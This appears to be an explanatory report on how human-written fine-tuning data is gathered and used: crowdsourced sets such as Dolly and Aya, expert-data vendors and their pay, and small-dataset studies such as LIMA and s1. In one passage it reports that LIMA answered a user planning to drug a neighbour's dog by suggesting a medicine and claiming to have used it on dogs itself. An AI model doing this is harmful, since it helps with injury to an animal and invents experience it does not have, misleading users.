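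*Free Dolly* (2023), Databricks' announcement, describes a contest for employees who already had full-time jobs, with a leaderboard that the company updated every night. Databricks had doubted that it would get 10,000 examples, but received more than 15,000 in a week. The tasks included answering questions about a Wikipedia passage, summarising, brainstorming, and writing poems and love letters. Employees could not use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, which was allowed only for some tasks.

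Collecting the data quickly reduced its quality. Databricks kept its guidelines short to encourage writers to finish, and warned that this might have made them follow the guidelines less rigorously. It later had to delete records in which the answer was identical to the instruction. A short program can find that fault, so its presence in the published file suggests that checks before release were light.

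Databricks made a more useful change halfway through, when it let employees answer questions that colleagues had written. People who write both the question and the answer can avoid anything they find hard, as candidates could in Meta's last writing test. Databricks employees still chose which questions to answer, and the company told them to pick only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. That probably reduced errors, but it also excluded questions that nobody on the staff felt able to answer. OpenAssistant separated the two roles more fully by assigning prompts and replies as different tasks.

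Aya's volunteers earned two points for an original example and up to three for work on an existing one: one for rating it, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the answer. At first, the points rewarded quantity. Halfway through the project, the organisers added a quality score, the average rating that other contributors gave to a person's examples, and displayed it on the leaderboard. In the accompanying guidelines, they urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Singh and colleagues report that answers became markedly longer after the change. They had no comparison group to confirm the cause, but the increase is consistent with the guidelines.

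Longer answers also had somewhat higher approval rates. The correlation between an example's length and its approval rate was 0.27, so length accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Singh and colleagues see this as a reason to favour longer examples. The correlation could equally mean that reviewers were following the same guidelines as the writers.

OpenAssistant's organisers sent mixed signals about length. Their written guidelines asked for concise replies, but the page where volunteers typed their answers had a progress bar meant to encourage longer ones. The organisers therefore partly influenced the length of the answers, even though nobody was paid by the word. Kilcher and colleagues also warn that some users may have entered text automatically instead of writing it themselves, and that the project's filters could not catch everything pasted from ChatGPT.

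### When peer review runs out of peers

In Aya's peer review, one person wrote an example, a second rated it and could edit it, and a third gave feedback on the edit. Edits made answers 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when the original came from another volunteer rather than an existing dataset.

This process kept the original draft when a reviewer edited it, whereas the paid review chains that some developers use replace a weak draft with a better one. The published set includes all 138,844 original examples and 43,641 edited versions of them. (The remaining 21,629 are edits of older datasets.) A developer who trains on the whole set therefore teaches the model both the draft and the correction, with nothing to show which one the reviewer preferred.

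Review also needs a second person who knows the language. In Zulu and in Sindhi, a single volunteer did all the writing and editing, so nobody else could catch that person's mistakes. Aya excluded languages with fewer than 50 contributions, but it had no minimum number of contributors. In a project like this, requiring at least two or three contributors per language might protect quality better than requiring a minimum number of examples.

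Larger languages also had problems. One contributor misunderstood what a prompt was and submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Standard Arabic, equal to nearly 2% of the whole set. The examples used a passage of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer, without any instruction to continue it. Such examples only teach a model to continue text, which a base model already does. A ten-minute entrance exercise would probably have revealed the misunderstanding at the start.

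### How good were the models?

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-12B, an open base model with 12 billion parameters, on OpenAssistant's data and asked people to compare its answers with those of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They received 7,042 comparisons in 348 submissions. Excluding ties, people preferred the OpenAssistant model 48.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.28 percentage points. The margin was calculated as if every comparison were independent, but each submission contained about 20, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, this was a strong result for a small model trained on the work of unpaid writers.

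It is weaker evidence that the answers were correct. In one sample exchange that Kilcher and colleagues print, a user asks why a short factorial program fails. The program counts down in twos and stops only at 1, so it never stops if it starts from an even number. GPT-3.5 identified this error. OpenAssistant's answer attributed the failure to the indentation and recommended importing a module the program did not need. Its answer in another sample included the false claim that soy milk contains casein from cows' milk. Someone comparing answers quickly may prefer a full and friendly one without noticing such mistakes.

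Databricks fine-tuned the same base model on Dolly. It had hoped that its staff would produce a better dataset than OpenAI's contractors had, but said it did not expect the resulting model, Dolly 2.0, to be state of the art. Databricks also found that Dolly 2.0 lacked some abilities of the original Dolly, such as writing well-formatted letters, even though the original had half as many parameters. The original had learned from Alpaca's set of about 52,000 model-written examples, which was more than three times as large, so the number and choice of tasks may explain the loss better than who wrote the answers. Because OpenAssistant and Dolly 2.0 share a base model, testing them against each other would be a better way to compare volunteers with employees than relying on either developer's own comparison.

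Volunteers can write examples that teach a model how to answer in a language, but a few thousand examples, however well written, are a poor substitute for including the language in the model's original training. Aya's volunteers contributed enough examples in Wolof, a West African language, for it to be included in the published dataset, although it was not among the 101 languages that the organisers had planned for. The organisers had taken that list from mT5, an existing multilingual base model. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that the project had to leave Wolof out when it trained its own assistant. This was presumably because the base model did not cover the language.

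The licences of all three datasets let other developers reuse them. AIKosh's *Databricks Dolly 15k*, a page on the Indian government's AI data portal, still offered Dolly in August 2026 and had recorded three downloads. This shows only that Dolly remains available. Many developers do not name the datasets they use for fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the open models of 2025 and 2026 were fine-tuned on examples written by these volunteers and employees.

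## How are domain experts recruited, and do their demonstrations make better models?

Databricks had very few doctors on its staff, and a developer that wants a cardiologist to answer a question about chest pain will probably have to pay one. Developers find such experts mainly through data vendors, which sign up professionals as independent contractors and sell their written answers, ratings and reviews.

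Mercor, one of the best-known vendors, began in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. It changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data, according to Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine for which he interviewed more than 30 data workers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at double that valuation and now also serves ordinary companies that want to adapt open models to their own work. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia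 Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Mercor's rivals include Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI, an offshoot of a job platform for students and recent graduates. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week, while Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees. These figures are hard to compare because Scale seems to count everyone registered with it, not just those working in a given week. Prolific, a British platform for data work, has also moved towards specialists. They now make up 30% of its participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

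Vendors recruit far beyond the lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers who get most of the attention. Dzieza found advertisements for chefs, archivists, private investigators, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, and one for experts in the humour of North American teenagers. Many applicants need the money. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and new graduates with advanced degrees.

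### Advertised pay

In October 2026, according to PYMNTS, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, specialists in condensed matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120. Handshake has advertised $75 an hour for commercial pilots and told them they needed no AI experience.

Individual advertisements tend to make news because they are unusual. The job board AITraining.jobs tallies the vendors' public listings daily in *The AI Training Rate Card*, which gives a broader but rougher picture. The table shows the vendors with the highest and lowest median hourly rates in four fields between November 7 and December 4, 2026.

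| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

The $400 offer to attorneys is nearly three times the highest median for law. Vendors' rates differ partly because they hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs found that the top vendor's rate was typically more than four times the bottom vendor's for similar work. A developer therefore can't infer much about a writer's expertise from the hourly rate alone.

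These are also vendors' advertised rates, not actual earnings, and they cover rating and checking as well as writing. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. Some still did well, including a playwright making $10,000 a month. Rates can be far lower outside the commercial market. POLLUX, the Russian evaluation project that published *Eye of Judgement*, paid its experts $10.73 an hour.

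### One recruitment, step by step

Dzieza follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya, who worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing until AI took over much of that work. She saw a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link took her to Mercor, which asked her to turn on her camera for an interview with an AI named Melvin. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation from Mercor and accepted.

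Melvin had a male voice and no face, and it asked specific questions about her résumé. Mercor had built its first AI interviewer in 2023 because its founders could not interview enough people themselves. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes that version as a 20-minute structured video assessment.

Mercor offered Katya a job a few weeks after the interview. To take it, she had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install software that monitored her computer. She then joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric for judging answers. One task took several hours, and reviewers elsewhere then checked the result. Managers never told her which developer would use the work.

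Dzieza mentions no trial task between Katya's interview and her first paid work, so the first substantial piece of her writing that anyone examined may have been work Mercor was paying for. Some projects do set tests, since workers whom Mercor moved to a new project in November 2025 asked whether they had to repeat earlier assessments. Another of Handshake's advertisements for pilots also mentions no trial task. It lists four steps: create an account, upload a résumé, verify your identity, and "get matched and onboarded into relevant projects". By contrast, Meta required candidates for Llama 2 to write at least six complete responses before accepting them.

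Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. The job was to rate conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A vendor that staffs projects this quickly has little time to check whether a good writer is also a good judge. Katya has applied for dozens of jobs on the platform and got three.

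Vendors hurry because developers' requests change with little warning, according to people across the industry who spoke to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. They write one batch, then stop while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then want only organic chemists, or biologists instead. Vendors therefore keep a surplus of approved people, which costs them almost nothing because contractors aren't paid between tasks.

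### Project Stagecraft

Handshake recruited the experts for Project Stagecraft, an OpenAI programme. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) draws on dozens of pages of project documents and an interview with a contractor. The contractor said the project had employed about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers and paid at least $50 an hour. A 439-row spreadsheet of jobs included pharmacists, commercial pilots, soil scientists, ranchers, music directors and emergency physicians.

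If each row was a separate occupation and people were spread evenly, seven to nine freelancers worked on each occupation. Recruitment was probably less even, so in some occupations two or three people may have written all the model's examples of the job. The total headcount overstates diversity, as it did in Aya.

Contractors invented a persona, such as a nurse practitioner, with a context, goals, reference material and a deliverable, for example a ten-page review of the medical literature on a disease. They had to write the request as they would to a colleague, and not add detail on the assumption that an AI would need it. Every step had to be possible on a computer. In one sample prompt, a theatre employs local musicians for touring Broadway shows, and the model must turn an excerpt from a union agreement into a payroll spreadsheet.

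Few generalists would have thought of that spreadsheet task, or known that a union agreement governs musicians' pay on a tour, though a generalist could probably have filled in the spreadsheet if given the agreement. Expertise therefore enters Stagecraft largely through the prompts. The instructions that Business Insider describes cover how to write a request in much more detail than how to answer one. Handshake's guide also lists evaluating the model's capabilities as one purpose of the data, so some of the material may never have become demonstrations.

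Handshake reviewed each submission twice, and OpenAI then reviewed it a third time. An industry expert did one of the Handshake reviews, concentrating on details specific to the job. These reviews came after the writing and involved more checking than Katya's recruitment did.

OpenAI has also sought work that wasn't made for training models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors for actual files from past and current jobs, along with the request that led to each one. OpenAI supplied a tool for removing confidential information. A slide deck made for a real client is a better guide to professional standards than one made for a training-data vendor. But it may also be the work of a whole team, and it may reflect one manager's preferences at the time.

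### What credentials, interviews and work samples measure

A licence is evidence that someone passed an examination in their field and has met the conditions for keeping the licence. That evidence matters when a wrong answer could hurt someone, and a vendor can check a licence quickly. But a licence doesn't show that someone can write a clear answer. Physicians, for example, explain things aloud to patients who can interrupt, and write notes for other physicians. A demonstration has to be clear to a stranger who can't ask what a word means until the answer is finished.

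Suppose 100 licensed physicians apply, and 40 of them write clearly for lay readers. A vendor that checks only licences accepts all 100, so 40% of its pool writes clearly. If it also asks for a trial answer, and an editor passes 80% of the clear writers and 20% of the others, the pool shrinks to 44 people, of whom 32, or 73%, write clearly. The editor doesn't check whether the medicine is right, so the vendor still needs the licence check and a medical reader for the trial answers.

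An interview about a résumé lies between the two. It can expose someone who can't discuss work they say they have done, but a fluent talker may do well without being able to write. An AI interviewer's main advantage is its low cost. Dzieza points out that vendors with automated interviews have no incentive to limit how many they hold. Automation lets them consider people a recruiter would never have had time to meet, but it also lets an advertisement attract any number of weak candidates at no cost to the vendor. As with Meta's 31-question test, a weaker field of applicants lowers the quality of those who pass, even if the interview doesn't change.

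Vendors often seem to hire people based on a broad match between a résumé and a job title. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how the vendor Outlier contacted Carla McCanna, a recent journalism graduate, through her university's Handshake portal. The recruiter told her that her skills suited a "writing expert" role. A journalism degree is a reasonable sign that someone can write, but it is little evidence that they can answer questions about a specialist subject such as tax.

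The best work sample would be demonstrations that a developer had already accepted, but confidentiality agreements prevent candidates from sharing them. One Mercor agreement allows workers to say little more than that they provided expertise in some field to improve models for a leading AI lab. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy keeps pay down because workers cannot prove what they have done. It must also make hiring less accurate, since vendors cannot see a candidate's work for competitors and have to rely on degrees and interviews.

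POLLUX tested specialists' knowledge and writing separately. Its organisers selected, trained and examined specialists and divided them into ten panels, each with a supervisor. Five panels covered styles of text (literary, scientific, journalistic, official and conversational), and others covered code, science and mathematics, and information seeking. Editors and translators had their own panels, so the project treated good prose as a specialism and did not expect it of every scientist. The entrance rule required candidates' answers to match supervisors' reference answers. This measured how well candidates judged texts, and the project read their writing to find out whether they could write to a brief.

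The panels wrote 2,100 prompts for testing models, work comparable in difficulty to writing demonstrations. The experts spent two hours on an average prompt of under 2,500 characters. They could not use the internet or printed sources, and supervisors checked that the texts were original. Two researchers then compared each prompt with the definition of its task and its level of difficulty. They sent 16% back for revision because the prompts did not match the brief, although the writers were specialists who had already passed an examination. Editors then corrected spelling and misprints. Experts in a field evidently do not automatically know what a particular dataset needs, so an organiser should expect to return a fair amount of work even from a well-chosen panel.

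### Do expert answers train better models?

Companies that sell expert labour say that expert demonstrations make better models. Foody writes that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it", and Handshake tells contractors in its manual for Stagecraft that their work "directly shapes how models understand real professional tasks". Neither statement is based on a comparison with cheaper writers, and neither Dzieza nor Business Insider describes one.

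Developers' private tests provide some evidence that expert demonstrations help, but they don't isolate the effect of expertise. Developers pause a chemistry project to see how a batch affected the model, and they presumably would not keep requesting more if the results were always poor. But because they compare the model before and after it sees more chemistry, an improvement could come from the chemists' knowledge or simply from a larger share of chemistry prompts in the training set. Generalists with a good textbook might have produced the same gain. Developers' spending doesn't settle the question either, because a growing part of it buys rubrics rather than answers.

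Zhang and colleagues' work on chess is the closest to a controlled comparison among the experiments discussed so far. At low temperature, stronger players' games did not produce a clearly stronger model. But chess is unusually well suited to learning from weak players, because many players face similar positions and make different blunders, whereas an assistant's training set often has one answer to each prompt. At temperature 1, the best writer in the pool limits how well the model can perform, at least when writers share the prompts equally, so hiring a better writer can raise that limit.

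Low-temperature sampling corrects scattered mistakes but not shared ones. If six of ten laypeople answering a legal question share a misconception, the model will repeat it, and adding more laypeople from the same population will not help. This suggests that lawyers, doctors or engineers help most on questions where untrained people confidently make the same mistake, and least where their mistakes vary.

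The superficial alignment hypothesis gives a reason not to pay for experts even there. If the base model was trained on the law reports, a demonstration need only teach it to answer in a helpful format, which a competent generalist can show. If it wasn't, a few thousand answers will hardly make up for the gap. The argument is weaker when the base model was trained on both the correct rule and the popular myth, because the demonstration then influences which of them the assistant repeats. It is also weaker for skills that people seldom write down. Some of Dzieza's interviewees had to write out every step they took to reach an ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. A pharmacist can record which drug interaction to rule out first, which a generalist might not learn from copying a reference book's list of interactions.

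A direct test would not be hard to design. A developer would collect a fixed set of prompts, half from experts and half from laypeople, and have both groups answer all of them under the same guide and length limits. It would then train two copies of one base model, one on each group's answers, and have other experts compare the models' responses to new questions without knowing which model was which. Mixing the prompts matters because when experts write both the questions and the answers, as in projects like Stagecraft, the questions might explain any improvement in the model.

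The test would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level. At 15 minutes each and $150 an hour, they would cost about $29,000. Writing 500 answers per group would cost another $180,000 if each answer took two hours and experts were paid $150 an hour and generalists $30. The total is less than 0.03% of what Mercor raised in November. The experiment would also need several dozen writers in each group, or a few unusually good or bad ones could decide the result. Adding a third group, generalists whose drafts an expert corrects, would make the experiment more useful, because specialists can usually read an answer faster than they can write one.

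## How few demonstrations are enough if they are carefully chosen?

If experts charge $150 an hour and spend two hours on each answer, answering the roughly 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's demonstration set would cost nearly $4 million, compared with $300,000 for 1,000 prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for the smaller number in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples and did no preference training. Meta later used 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2.

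### Where LIMA's 1,000 examples came from

Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts, but they wanted every answer in the same helpful AI assistant style. They took three-quarters of the examples from public websites, where people had been writing for each other. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) | Share of all answer text |
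|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | 10% |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers. The researchers sampled from 75 technical sites and 99 others in a way that kept the biggest sites from dominating. Within each site, they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own, then the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. A program discarded answers that were under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. It also removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code.

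The how-to articles on wikiHow needed less work. The researchers used each title as the prompt and the article as the answer, changing "This article" at the start to "The following answer". Reddit users often give the most votes to jokes, so the researchers picked 150 stories, poems and similar pieces from the site by hand. They took another 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and edited some to match their own style.

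They wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves and tried to keep the tone uniform. Many of the answers first acknowledge the question, a habit that a model can easily pick up. Early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model's performance, perhaps because it works like an instruction to think step by step.

The researchers' own answers make up a fifth of the examples but only about a tenth of the text, while wikiHow supplies roughly half of the text. WikiHow's share in training was probably a little lower, because the researchers cut off texts at 2,048 tokens. If training weights every token equally, as in the loss formula, wikiHow's editors had more influence on the model than you would expect from the number of examples.

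### How good was the model?

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against the April 2023 version of GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training. LIMA also did better than a copy of LLaMA 65B that the researchers had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples. These results are very good for a model trained on 1,000 examples, but the workers still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

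The researchers had also written 230 of the 300 test prompts. One group wrote prompts for training and another wrote prompts for testing, but Zhou and colleagues admit that the groups had been in close contact beforehand and that signs of this contact are visible in the data. This may have given LIMA an advantage over its rivals. However, when the researchers graded 20 of LIMA's answers to kinds of prompt that the training set lacked, only four failed.

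LIMA was weak on safety. Its training set contained just 13 harmful or toxic prompts, with answers that refused some or all of the request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user proposed to drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model suggested a medicine and claimed to have used it on dogs before. The researchers had filtered first-person answers out of the Stack Exchange data, but removing examples of a habit does not teach the model to avoid one it has already learned from the web.

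Adding a few examples sometimes made a large difference. The original 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, writing ten themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comments. After retraining, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. In another experiment, six examples with unusual formatting requirements taught the model to write structured documents such as a marketing plan, although none of the six was a marketing plan. These tests were small, and the researchers graded the conversations themselves, but the drop in failures is unlikely to be chance.

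### Quality, variety and quantity

Zhou and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time. They fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different sets of examples and had GPT-3.5 score the resulting answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

With 2,000 examples in each set, filtered Stack Exchange answers beat unfiltered ones by 0.5 points. The filtered answers also beat wikiHow articles. The researchers took this as evidence that varied prompts help, since every wikiHow prompt is a how-to question. Making the Stack Exchange set as much as 16 times larger brought no improvement.

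The first result is hard to interpret because the judge was told to give a 6 only to answers that used "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists", and a 5 to equally insightful answers that were poorly organised. The judge was also told to give lower scores to answers that lacked detail, and the filter had removed every answer shorter than 1,200 characters. Some of the 0.5 points may therefore reflect length and layout rather than more accurate or useful content.

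The result for variety is a little more convincing, because a bias towards layout should have helped wikiHow, whose articles are long and divided into steps. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the two sites differ in many ways besides their prompts. The result for quantity is narrower than LIMA's full title, *Less Is More for Alignment*, implies. All the additional examples came from the same site and passed through the same filter, so the experiment shows only that more examples of this kind did not raise a helpfulness score. It did not test whether more examples improve accuracy, or whether 16 times as many examples from new sources would help.

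### Do more examples teach new skills?

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how small the set can be or how well the model must then perform.

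Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested it on tasks with checkable answers. They did the work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the answer. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on progressively larger sets and found that scores $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ according to

$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

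where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The fitted curve gives about 36% correct after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each tenfold increase multiplies the score by 1.35. For programming, where $b$ is 23.43, it multiplies the score by only 1.10. (The formula can't hold indefinitely, since the mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.)

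To see what the models were learning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the models' wrong answers. Formatting errors mostly disappeared within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training sets grew.

They also trained one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it chose the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy less than 1% of the time. This is evidence against using general comparisons like this one to decide how much data is enough, at least for mathematics. On questions that require combining two facts, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model.

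The rising curves are weaker evidence, because models given more examples also received more training. Every run made three passes over its data, so by the published settings the Llama 3 model received 150 updates with 100 examples and about 1,400 with 7,500. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of updates constant for long reasoning examples and found that repeating a small set many times worked much better than seeing a large set once or a few times, though nobody yet knows why. The same may not be true of short school problems, but a fairer test would have given the model as many updates with 100 examples as with 7,500.

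That finding also offers another explanation for LIMA's success. Zhou and colleagues trained the model for 15 passes over the data and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers to 50 held-out prompts. As with InstructGPT, the answers improved even while the model's predictions of unseen text got worse. A set of 1,000 examples may do well partly because it is small enough for developers to train on repeatedly.

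### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied that critics and supporters had been arguing about undefined words. They replaced "knowledge" and "capabilities" with a quantity that researchers can estimate. A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score of $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program that achieves that score. If the program may also use a model's weights $\theta$ at no cost, the complexity becomes

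$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to the model. Without a model, a program that solves 70% of school mathematics problems would presumably have to be very long, since it must handle English, plan a solution and calculate. The hypothesis now states that for many such tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available.

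No method can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. The first puts instructions or examples in the model's prompt, the second fine-tunes the model on examples stored in the program, and the third contains a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. They used the model to compress the text, so a token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the SFT loss in different units. A demonstration close to what the model would have written therefore adds very little to the program's length.

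The programs were small. Before tuning, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as 90 words of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Another program of 3,992 bits raised a smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The best results on following precise instructions required a program of a little over a megabyte.

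This is compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a 151-kilobyte program, so about 275 times as much information raised its score by six points. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that reaching the highest possible score may take far more, which is why they put the score into the definition. They decline to say how short a program must be to count as "superficial", so the dispute is now about where to set that threshold. A model can have most of a skill before fine-tuning and still need a lot of training to perfect it.

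Another limitation of program length, for a developer deciding how many demonstrations to buy, is that it leaves out the work of finding the program. A few kilobytes of adjustments might come from training on thousands of examples, and the researchers tried many settings for each method. A short program shows that the base model needed little new information, but not that anyone could have written the right 20 demonstrations at the first attempt.

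The same experiments suggest that a small set of demonstrations should achieve more if the model has already been trained as an assistant. With Olmo3-7B as a base model, the best GSM8K score required a program of about five million bits. After the model's usual post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of the reason may be that the post-training had included practice problems for these tests.

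### Small sets for reasoning

Most later experiments with tiny sets have begun from such a model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted to build a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before answering. They collected 59,029 questions, and Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning and answer for each. They removed questions with technical faults and any that either of two smaller models could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the rest, spread over 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. People set the rules for choosing the questions and wrote most or all of them, but wrote none of the answers.

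Muennighoff and colleagues used the 1,000 chosen examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an existing assistant, in 26 minutes. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave 36.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the full set led to one more correct answer than the chosen 1,000, and the random set led to four fewer. On a test of 500 easier problems, the random set scored 90.6% and the chosen set 93.0%. Careful selection evidently matters more for hard problems, though the researchers tried only one random draw.

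An automatic grader judged just 53.6% of the chosen answers correct. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning, and they think the model had already learned how to reason during its original training. The result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis better than the idea that the model learned mathematics from the examples.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same assistant on 817 problems selected from tens of millions, and reached 57.1% on the AIME. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models. The researchers studied the correct solutions together, agreed on what made a solution good, and used rules and a language model to select the best one for each problem. Because people and models both wrote solutions, the result cannot be credited to either alone.

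In one experiment, Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality. A model trained on the top level scored about 15 points higher than one trained on the bottom level. They defined quality partly by how often a solution included checks of the work, so the top level also contained longer and more cautious text. In another experiment, they gave the same 817 examples to an older Qwen model of the same size, whose original training had included less and poorer mathematics, and it scored 10.0%. They reasonably conclude that a small set works only if the model already has the necessary knowledge.

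The clearest comparison of human and model writers comes from an experiment that started from a base model. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that 20 examples written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, were enough to turn the base version of Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model. Examples by human annotators worked less well, even after several rounds of editing. People usually write up a solution after they have found it and leave out the wrong turns, which may be the most useful part for training a reasoning model. Vendors hire some experts to write out their thoughts in a chatbot's voice, which people seem to do badly.

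There is also evidence that reasoning is less superficial than ordinary assistant behaviour. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took answers from a large reasoning model and checked at each point whether other models would have chosen the same next token. Most disagreements involved words such as "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of sentences, which looks like a difference of style. But an ordinary assistant and its base model agree more and more as an answer continues, whereas disagreement with the reasoning model fell to about 20% of tokens and then rose again to about 30%. A small reasoning model did not show the same gap, so size alone cannot explain it.

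There are fewer independent replications than the number of papers suggests. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the same team built the successor to s1, which comes in several sizes and was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the original s1 result again. Pengfei Liu, LIMA's second author, also worked on LIMO and the two agent projects below, and Luke Zettlemoyer worked on both LIMA and s1. The experiment with 20 examples is therefore especially useful. It supports the claim about small sets, but it also shows that human writers did worse.

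### Small sets for agents

An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, so one demonstration can be as long as a book. For *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks until they had completed each one, and recorded everything. The students guided the work, while GPT-5 wrote the reasoning and the commands. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, so the 78 examples contain about 3.3 million, more than four times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples.

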